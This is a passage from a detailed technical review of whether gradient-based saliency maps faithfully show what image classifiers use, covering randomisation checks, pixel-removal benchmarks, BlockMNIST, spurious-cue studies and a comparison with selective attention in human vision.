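For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation between maps made before and after randomisation stayed high if the researchers dropped the signs of the values, but fell to zero almost immediately if they kept them. In the maps of one photograph, the shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible after several rounds of randomisation. The shape survives because both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, as *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed. A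 map of human gaze has no negative values, so a comparison with gaze will usually drop the signs. A saliency map could then keep its bird shape, and perhaps much of its match with human gaze, after the network had lost everything it had learned about birds.

Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace edges. They showed this with a network that slides one random filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a photo of a dog on a plain lawn, the same pattern of ReLUs is active across the lawn, so the gradient is the same there. The pattern changes at the edge of the dog, so the outline shows up in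 the map.

If a method passes these tests, its maps depend on the network's weights but may still not depend on the network's decision. The teapot network would pass the weight test because its teapot is stored in the weights, so randomising them would erase it. Passing the tests therefore does not resolve the objection about shared functions.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation maps change so little when a network's weights are random. They begin with a small convolutional network whose weights are all random. Each filter responds to a small patch of the image, and its ReLU passes the response only if the dot product of the filter and the patch is positive. Every active filter therefore points at least partly in the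 same direction as the patch.

Suppose that a patch has just two pixels, with values (1, 0), and that four filters are active. Two have weights of (0.6, 0.8) and two have weights of (0.6, −0.8). In each pair, one filter raises the class score with a weight of +1 and the other lowers it with a weight of −1. The plain gradient adds up all four filters with these signs and gets (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the two negative signals and adds the remaining filters:

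(0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0)

This is the original patch, slightly brighter. The same happens at every patch, so the patches together form a copy of the image. Choosing another class makes no difference, because it only changes which of the random filters have positive signals.

Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, while the plain gradient gives random noise. The single-filter network above behaves differently because it gives all its responses the same positive weight, so there are no opposite signs to cancel. The filters must also be small for guided backpropagation to reproduce the image this well. In one experiment, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer copy than a network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the entire image.

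In a trained network the copy is only partial. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues found that in a trained 16-layer network, the units in the first layer after the convolutions all gave nearly the same map, so combining them in different proportions for "dog" and "cat" made little difference. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

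Nie and colleagues' other evidence that the plain gradient is sensitive to the class is less convincing. Over 10,000 images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation. But the same contrast appeared in a network with random weights, which has not learned any classes. Two maps of random noise also differ a great deal, so a large difference need not mean that the maps depend on the class.

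Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found similar failures in a wider group of methods that alter the backward pass. Of the eight they analysed, only DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) produced maps that depended on the later layers. Several of the others fail because each backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix (a grid of numbers) with no negative entries, and repeated multiplication of this kind makes different signals more alike. Suppose each layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), and the signal for "dog" starts as (1, 0) and the signal for "cat" as (0, 1). After three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which would produce almost identical maps. In one of the paper's examples, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

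This proof does not cover guided backpropagation, whose matrices can have negative entries, so Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis for that method. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues used, which had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. The corrected maps do change when these layers are randomised, which agrees with the theory because the early layers determine which patches remain in the map.

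The theory also implies that a guided backpropagation map could agree closely with human attention just by reproducing the textured parts of the photograph, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

### Criticisms of the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the original results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. Similarity between the two maps is therefore not necessarily due to a flaw in the method.

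They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso's group of objects determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the espresso and the baboon when the network was random, but only the espresso after training. In another task, an image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. Both methods highlighted whichever the network had learned to name, the digit or the added shape.

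Guided backpropagation therefore depends on training in some tasks. This is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because the convolutional layers can learn to filter out baboons during training. However, Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, not maps for different classes within one network, so their results do not show that guided backpropagation can explain why a network chose "dog" over "cat".

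Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the use of these tests to rank methods. The tests reward maps for changing as much as possible, which favours noise. They proved that, for a common measure of similarity, a map of unrelated random speckle scores close to the best possible result. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise too.

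Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. Places that strongly activate the lower layers will probably still have a large effect on the output, even through random weights. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with their original values after a layer was randomised, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

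The same researchers covered the most highly rated regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better in this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. This result is compatible with the theory that the method merely redraws the image, because most photographs in such collections show a single object. A method that redraws textured regions will often mark that object, and blurring the object will lower the output whether or not the map explains the choice of class.

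Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test, not to rank the methods that pass. On that basis, the plain gradient's pass gives only modest support to premise 1, since a noisy map would also pass. Guided backpropagation still has a serious problem, because neither criticism explains why its maps hardly change when one asks about a different class.

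Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) partly defend the maps in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They extend the result of Nie and colleagues to several related methods and argue that the maps show the information in the image that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. But their proof concerns a network with random weights, where the map resembles the image even though the network has not learned to make any decision. It is hard to see how that resemblance could show what a trained network uses.

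Researchers still use randomisation tests and have tried to correct their faults. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages over noisy copies to reduce the influence of noise, and another that avoids biased similarity measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues and runs the test to supplement other evidence. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still treats a larger change in the map as stronger evidence that the map depends on the weights, an inference open to the objection about noise.

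Randomising every layer at once avoids the problem of intact lower layers. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies this test to a new method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. Over 100 photographs, the maps from the trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.278, and the areas they selected overlapped by about 4 per cent. The method therefore does more than trace edges, although some of the structure in its maps remains when the network is untrained.

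## Tests of whether gradient maps find the features a network uses

If a classifier depends on a dog's face, hiding the face should change its answer more than hiding an equal area of lawn. Most tests of premise 2 rely on this idea. Researchers remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's performance drops. But a photograph with holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the holes can lower performance regardless of what they hide.

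### Deleting and inserting pixels

In a deletion test, researchers blank out an image step by step, starting with the pixels the map marks as most important, and record the network's confidence in its answer after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so a faithful map should give a large area.

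Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much blanking out pixels lowers accuracy apart from the information it removes. They used a 50-layer convolutional network that correctly classified 76.68 per cent of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. When they blanked out a random 90 per cent of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained a new network on photographs with 90 per cent of the pixels missing, and it reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. Even a random map would have scored well in a deletion test of that network, because removing the pixels it selected would have sharply lowered accuracy.

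The results of deletion tests also depend on how parts of the image are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three groups (no lesion, benign and malignant). They removed patches in several ways, including painting them black and leaving them out of the transformer's calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four kinds of map, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell, and gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights across its layers.

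| Map | Patches painted black | Patches left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

With black patches, a random map did about as well as the three methods, and slightly better than HiResCAM. When the researchers left the patches out, all three clearly beat the random map. A hospital that ran only the first test might conclude that none of these maps is useful.

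Poolpol and colleagues also found that some comparisons between methods are unfair, because some maps explain one diagnosis while others, such as those made from attention weights alone, are the same for every diagnosis. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, using the absolute values of the gradients, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being specific to one diagnosis, which is some evidence for premise 1. The study covers one network, which was right about only 57 per cent of the test scans, and it did not include plain pixel gradients.

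Recent work on vision transformers still relies on deletion. *DAVE* (2026) uses it to compare gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad with newer methods on four transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) sets an image's 196 patches to zero one after another, which is open to the same objection as painting them black. It reduces the problem by removing the patches in both orders and subtracting one area from the other. Both orders blank the same number of patches at each step, so some of the damage cancels out. On ImageNet, a map made only from attention weights scored 0.27, and AGCAM, which also uses gradients, scored 0.37.

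A map can also score well in an insertion test because it was optimised directly for that test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that such maps can achieve leading scores, but that the network then reaches its answer on the partly restored images through internal computations that the intact photograph does not support.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It has four steps:

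1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their importance according to a map.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network learns to treat the blanks as uninformative, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information. The researchers trained five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed, on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. The table shows accuracy with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means the method was better at finding informative pixels.

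| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Food | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| At random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient, signs kept | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |

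The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better, leaving an accuracy of 83.14 per cent on food and 65.02 per cent on birds.

This result understates how well gradient maps perform, because the ranking kept the signs of the slopes. A pixel with a slope of −5 ranked below one with a slope of 0, although a gradient map would show the first pixel as very bright. Hooker and colleagues also squared the slopes, which ranks pixels only by how large their slopes are. In this fairer test of gradient maps, all three methods did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result.

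SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the slopes in each noisy copy before averaging them, did far better. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so scattered holes are easy to fill in and the object stays recognisable. The test may therefore favour maps that are concentrated as well as maps that are right. Removing randomly placed blobs for comparison would help separate the two effects.

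The shape of the blanked-out regions can also reveal the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test blanks it out. The retrained network can then learn which side the blank is on, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly.

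Rong and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits the retrained network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give once the pattern is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information the pattern gives by itself. The third is the information the pattern would add to the altered image. In the example, the remaining pixels add nothing, the pattern fully determines the side (1 bit), and the third term is zero because the altered image already shows where the blank is. The total is 1 bit, so the retrained network can be right every time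 even though the object is gone.

Their remedy, ROAD, hides the pattern by filling each hole with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise. It also needs no retraining and uses up to 99 per cent less computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD for this reason.

### Information and use

Even without leaks, retraining shows only whether the removed pixels carried information about the label that the rest of the image lacked, whereas premise 2 concerns what the first network used. Suppose every dog in a collection has a visible snout and a red collar, and the first network relies entirely on snouts. A faithful map marks the snouts. When researchers remove them and retrain, the new network learns to use the collars and accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful map fails the test.

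In an artificial example, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining the classifier, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that only the test with retraining exposed the ranking as bad. However, all 16 features shared a common disturbance, so the 12 acted as suppressor variables. The original classifier did use them, and the test without retraining correctly measured the drop in accuracy from removing them.

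Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but it means that a fall in accuracy is more informative than no fall, and most of the results that count against gradient maps are cases where accuracy did not fall.

### Comparing the brightest and darkest pixels

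Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested a statement close to premise 2, which they call assumption (A). It holds that pixels with larger gradients, ignoring signs, are more relevant to the network's prediction than pixels with smaller ones. Since this is a claim about two groups of pixels, they compared the two groups directly, using a measure called DiffROAR:

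DiffROAR(A, k) = PredPower(top k% of A) − PredPower(bottom k% of A)

Here A is a ranking of each image's pixels and k is the percentage kept. PredPower is the accuracy a network of the same design can reach when given only the kept pixels, with all others set to zero. If a network trained on the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels reaches 70 per cent accuracy and one trained on the lowest-ranked 10 per cent reaches 60 per cent, DiffROAR is 10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the lower-ranked pixels were more useful.

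The researchers applied the measure to ordinary networks and to robust networks, which they had trained so that small changes to an image barely change the output. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and much higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | About zero for most k | Positive |
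| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50-layer convolutional | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | 18-layer convolutional | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

For both collections of photographs, a new network learned more from the pixels that were dark in the gradient map than from the bright ones. Robust training reversed this, and training networks to resist larger changes raised the scores further. On the house numbers, when only 5 per cent of the pixels were kept, accuracy was about 40 points higher with one robust network's brightest pixels than with its darkest.

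Three other convolutional network designs gave less extreme results on CIFAR-10. With 20 per cent of the pixels kept, the scores were roughly −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, and about 15 points each after robust training. It is therefore safer to describe gradient maps from ordinary networks as no better than chance than as worse than chance. Using the gradient of the loss instead of the class score led to the same conclusion, so a function shared by all the class scores cannot explain the failure.

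Shah and colleagues acknowledge DiffROAR's main weakness, which is that it assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. The snout and collar example shows that this assumption can be false. Leaks are also possible, because a network can easily detect which pixels are zero. The researchers got the same results when they repeated the test with random noise instead of zeros, but noise is also easy to detect. Both the bright-pixel and the dark-pixel images could leak, so it is hard to say whether leaks would increase or decrease the difference.

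### BlockMNIST

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built a set of images in which they knew where the information was. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains the same pattern in every image, a square with two diagonals. Either block is equally likely to be on top. The test requires no retraining, because a map of the original network should be bright over the digit and dark over the pattern.

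The gradient maps of ordinary networks were bright over both blocks, while those of robust networks were bright only over the digit. The researchers got the same results with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

The test works only if the networks ignore the null block. Accuracy alone cannot show this, although Shah and colleagues infer it from their networks' 99.99 per cent accuracy. The null block carries no information about the label, but a network could use it to locate the digit, since a pattern on top means a digit below, and still make no mistakes. Shah and colleagues provide better evidence by setting every pixel of the null block to zero, which left the predictions unchanged for almost every image. The networks therefore did not need the pattern to choose the right label.

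Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They tried five other methods on the ordinary networks, and all five also marked the null block. One was occlusion, the sliding-square method that Zeiler and Fergus used on the Pomeranian. An occlusion map is bright over the null block only if covering part of the pattern there changes the output, so the networks' scores seem to have depended on the null block even though their labels did not.

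### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues attribute the bright null blocks to feature leakage, in which a gradient map marks the places where the signal lies in other images as well as in this one. When the digit is in the lower block, digits still often appear in the upper block in other images, and a few strokes added there could change the score. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always on top. The gradient maps were then bright over the digit and dark over the pattern, as the explanation predicts.

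They also proved a theorem about a simplified version of the problem. Suppose that each image is a row of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are 0. The last five never carry any signal. An image might be

(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right. Its gradient is 1 at those five positions and 0 elsewhere, so the map cannot show which of the five holds the signal. Every linear classifier has this limitation, because its gradient is the same for every image. A network with a hidden layer could in principle have a large gradient only where the signal is.

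The theorem implies that ordinary training need not produce such a network. It covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLUs, and allows each position to be a block of several numbers with some weak noise. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges for a network of this kind, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, which makes its least certain correct answer as certain as possible. Shah and colleagues proved that the problem has a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient is equally large in every block where the signal can appear and zero in every block where it cannot.

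The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but training may not find it, and real networks have finite width and can have more than one hidden layer. The researchers therefore trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number problem. The ordinary network's gradient was equally large at all five positions. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each number had a large gradient only at the position with the signal.

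In these examples, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since raising any of the first five numbers would raise the score. But it doesn't show which inputs produced this particular output. For the ten-number image, gradient × input would give the right answer, because the empty positions are zero. This doesn't work in BlockMNIST, because the null block contains visible lines. Integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, marked the null block too.

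Whether the networks "use" the null block depends on which changes to the image one allows. Putting a digit there might well change the prediction, but the image would then have two digits, which never occurs in the collection. Birchfield's cars without a white square posed the same difficulty. Shah and colleagues accept that the gradient's response to possible digits is natural in hindsight, but they object that a viewer who sees a bright null block will conclude that the pattern mattered.

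Leakage might also raise the correlation between gradient maps and maps of human gaze. Leakage from photographs with a central dog could brighten the middle of the gradient map even when the dog is in a corner, and people also tend to look at the middle. No experiment described here measures the size of this effect in ordinary photographs.

### Planting a false cue

BlockMNIST images are very simple. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, which are more realistic. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class so that networks would learn to rely on this cue.

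They then checked that each network had learned the cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue and class. This tests directly whether the network uses the cue, because only the image changes.

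The researchers scored each map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that marked only the cue. Unrelated images usually score below 0.1 on this measure, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. The results below are for plain gradient maps of images with the tag.

| Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

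Gradient maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network did not, and for the dogs slightly more strongly. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that a network depends on it. This may be partly because a tag has sharp edges, and gradient maps can trace edges even in untrained networks. Guided backpropagation scored highest for networks that relied on the tag (0.76 to 0.88), but it scored nearly as high for those that did not (0.61 to 0.81). None of the methods reliably revealed a network's dependence on background blur.

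Adebayo and colleagues also compared the gradient maps of the two kinds of network on images without the tag, which an engineer who had never suspected a tag would use. The maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. The scores support this less clearly, since the researchers describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, which means the maps did differ. The main difficulty is that an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and no reason to think that a tag is missing from them.

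They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3 to classifiers that relied on a false cue, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. Those who saw only the predictions gave a median of 4. The maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

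*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations from networks with and without a false cue can be told apart, and argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues. However, telling two networks apart is easier than working out what is wrong with one of them.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

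Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some methods can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about a network. Their theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for a baseline. It is linear if the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorems do not apply to them.

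The questions are about how the output would respond if a feature changed, including whether the model depends on a false cue. A case with only one feature shows how a complete method can fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so integrated gradients assigns the feature a contribution of 1 in each. But their slopes at the input are 1 and −1, so raising the feature slightly would raise f and lower g. The contribution alone therefore doesn't show which way the output would move.

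Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that the plain gradient answers this question correctly when the change is tiny. It is not enough for larger changes, because a function can rise at first and then fall. In the researchers' experiments on image data, all the methods tested performed close to chance.

The theorems describe what can happen across a wide class of models that includes neural networks, but they do not show that integrated gradients fails for any particular trained network. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, a broader claim than Bilodeau and colleagues proved. The practical advice that follows from the theorems is to choose a specific question, such as whether removing the collar would change the label, and answer it by running the network on edited images.

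### What the maps still do well

Gradient maps are useful for choosing which edits to try. If an engineer already suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the map for an image that contains the tag and for the class that the tag indicates. If the tag is bright in the map, the engineer has reason to remove it from the image and see whether the prediction changes. The map would be little help if the network relied on a blurred background instead, or if the image did not contain the tag.

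Dark areas of a gradient map can also be informative. In the ten-number problem, the gradient was zero at the positions that never carried a signal, and in the version of BlockMNIST with the digit always on top, the maps correctly left the pattern dark. A gradient map may be better at showing which positions a network has learned to use across a whole dataset than at showing which ones held the evidence in a single image. Saturation limits this use because it can darken features the network depends on.

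Gradient maps from robust networks did much better, passing both DiffROAR and BlockMNIST. Premise 2 is therefore a reasonable approximation for these networks, at least on the images that Shah and colleagues tried. However, most classifiers that people want to explain have not been trained to be robust.

### Why an expert's outline is not a test of use

Medical studies often compare a Grad-CAM map with a radiologist's outline of the diseased area on a chest X-ray. They measure how much the map overlaps with the outline, or whether the map's brightest point falls inside it. This tests whether the map could help a doctor find the disease, but not whether it shows the features the network uses, because the network may rely on something other than what the radiologist considers relevant.

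Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful map would mark the tag and score zero for overlap with the radiologist's outline, while a map that always marked the lungs, whatever the network used, would score well. Low overlap can also have other causes, such as a Grad-CAM grid too coarse to trace a small lesion.

Researchers nevertheless use overlap as evidence of faithfulness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* measures how well its maps match the outlines of objects in photographs, and presents the results as part of its evidence that the maps are more faithful. This would be sound if the network were known to rely on the whole object and nothing else, but the map is usually meant to find out what the network relies on. Networks can also rely on things that cannot be outlined in an image. Adebayo and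 colleagues mention a network trained to detect hip fractures that based its decisions on the type of scanner.

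## Selective attention, and whether an ordinary network has it

Even if premise 2 held perfectly and a gradient map marked exactly the pixels a classifier used, the classifier would still only be using some parts of a photograph more than others. Under premise 3, this counts as selective attention, but vision scientists usually use the term more narrowly.

### What vision scientists mean by the term

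Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, describe attention as the ability to prioritise information relevant to a current goal and ignore the rest. It enhances some parts of the world at the expense of others. They illustrate this with an experiment by Hermann von Helmholtz, who sat in a dark room with his eyes fixed on the middle of a page of text, attended to an area to one side, and lit the page for an instant. He made out several groups of letters in the attended area but few elsewhere, and he missed even letters close to where he was looking.

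Helmholtz's attention was covert, whereas in overt attention the eyes move to the attended place. A goal can direct attention, or a stimulus can draw it. According to *Unraveling Causal Mechanisms of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Visuospatial Attention*, a brief flash draws attention to its location even if it doesn't predict where the next target will appear. Attention can also favour a place or a feature. Hu and Jacobs (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, give the example of looking for a red book left on an upper shelf. Remembering the shelf directs attention to a place, and remembering the cover directs it to red books.

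### Cueing and inattentional blindness

Psychologists often study covert attention with the Posner cueing task. *Neural correlates of the deployment of spatial attention* (Smith and Baker, 2025) reports a version in which 37 people kept their eyes on a small cross. A face appeared in the centre for 200 milliseconds, with its eyes turned left or right. About half a second after it vanished, a striped disc appeared on one side for 200 milliseconds, and the participants reported whether its upper or lower half had the higher contrast. The face looked towards the side where the disc would appear in 75 per cent of the 800 trials. On those trials, people responded 51 milliseconds faster and were 3 per cent more accurate than on the others.

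The cue pointed left or right, while the question was about the upper and lower halves, so the cue gave no hint about the answer. Smith and Baker also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. From about 300 milliseconds after the cue appeared, a computer program could use the recordings to identify the cue's direction more often than chance. The disc had not yet appeared, so the cue had already changed brain activity. The cue affected accuracy less reliably than speed. In a second experiment, with 22 people and an arrow as the cue, a correct cue made people faster but not more accurate.

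The difference between correctly and wrongly cued trials could come from faster responses after a correct cue, slower responses after a wrong one, or both. Posner separated the two effects by adding a neutral cue. Smith and Baker report that, compared with neutral trials, people were 25 milliseconds faster when the cue was right and 40 milliseconds slower when it was wrong.

Inattentional blindness, in which people occupied with one task fail to notice something in plain view, is a more dramatic example of the downside of selective attention. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on it with more than 25,000 people. In one, people counted how often squares of a given colour, black or white, bounced off the sides of a frame. For most of them, an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Afterwards,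 57.3 per cent of these people said they had noticed nothing new. The figure was about 29 per cent when the shape matched the colour of the squares they were counting and about 87 per cent when it had the other colour, so what people missed depended strongly on their task.

As a group, the people who denied noticing the shape still did better than chance when asked to choose its colour and outline. In another experiment, a red line appeared for a fifth of a second, and 63.6 per cent of those who had not noticed it picked the correct side, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Attending to one thing can therefore weaken the perception of another without eliminating it.

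### The normalisation model

Reynolds and Heeger (2009) proposed an explanation of how favouring one object can weaken the response to another. In their normalisation model, attention changes the gain of neurons, which is the factor that multiplies their input. The neurons then compete, because the model divides each one's input by a total that includes its neighbours' inputs. In a form that *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* applies to hearing, a neuron's response is

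R = A × E / (σ + pooled A × E)

where E is the input from the stimulus, A is the gain set by attention, σ is a constant, and "pooled" means added up over the neuron and its neighbours, with a weight for each.

Suppose that one neuron responds to a terrier's face and another to a red ball. Each has an input of 10, σ is 10, and all the weights are 1. Without attention, both gains are 1 and both responses are 10 / (10 + 20), or about 0.33. If the viewer attends to the face and the gain of its neuron doubles, the pooled total rises from 20 to 30. The response to the face becomes 20/40 = 0.5, and the response to the ball becomes 10/40 = 0.25. The response to the ball has fallen by a quarter, although its own input and gain have not changed. *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal* explains that the suppression in this model comes from the division rather than directly from attention.

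### Four criteria

These findings suggest four criteria for selective attention.

1. Limited capacity: the system cannot process everything fully at once.
2. A cost elsewhere: giving priority to one place or feature makes processing worse for others.
3. Immediate redirection: a new goal changes the priorities at once, without retraining.
4. A change in processing: priority affects how the system represents the image, and not only how it weighs the evidence in its final decision.

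The third criterion applies only to attention that follows a goal, since a flash can attract attention without one. The other three are open to dispute in some cases. *The gorilla in the machine* (Belledonne and Yildirim, 2026) offers some support for the first. Its model of inattentional blindness has limited resources, so it represents the objects that matter for the task one by one and groups the rest into summaries that need little computation. The model reproduces which objects people notice, and simplified versions do not.

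The fourth criterion is more controversial. *Computational models of the Posner simple and choice reaction time tasks* argues that a cue works by changing the viewer's expectations about where the target will be, which affects the decision but need not make the image clearer. If this is right, some well-known effects of attention would not meet the fourth criterion.

### Applying the criteria to a classifier and its map

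An ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the photograph of the terrier and the ball, and finding a snout does not leave fewer filters for the ball. Clutter still makes its task harder. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) gave a 16-layer network detectors for single categories, such as "toaster" or "bathtub". The detectors were right for 64.4 per cent of images made by overlaying two photographs and 55.6 per cent of images with four photographs in a grid, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This is a kind of limited capacity, but the network had no way to do better on one object by doing worse on another.

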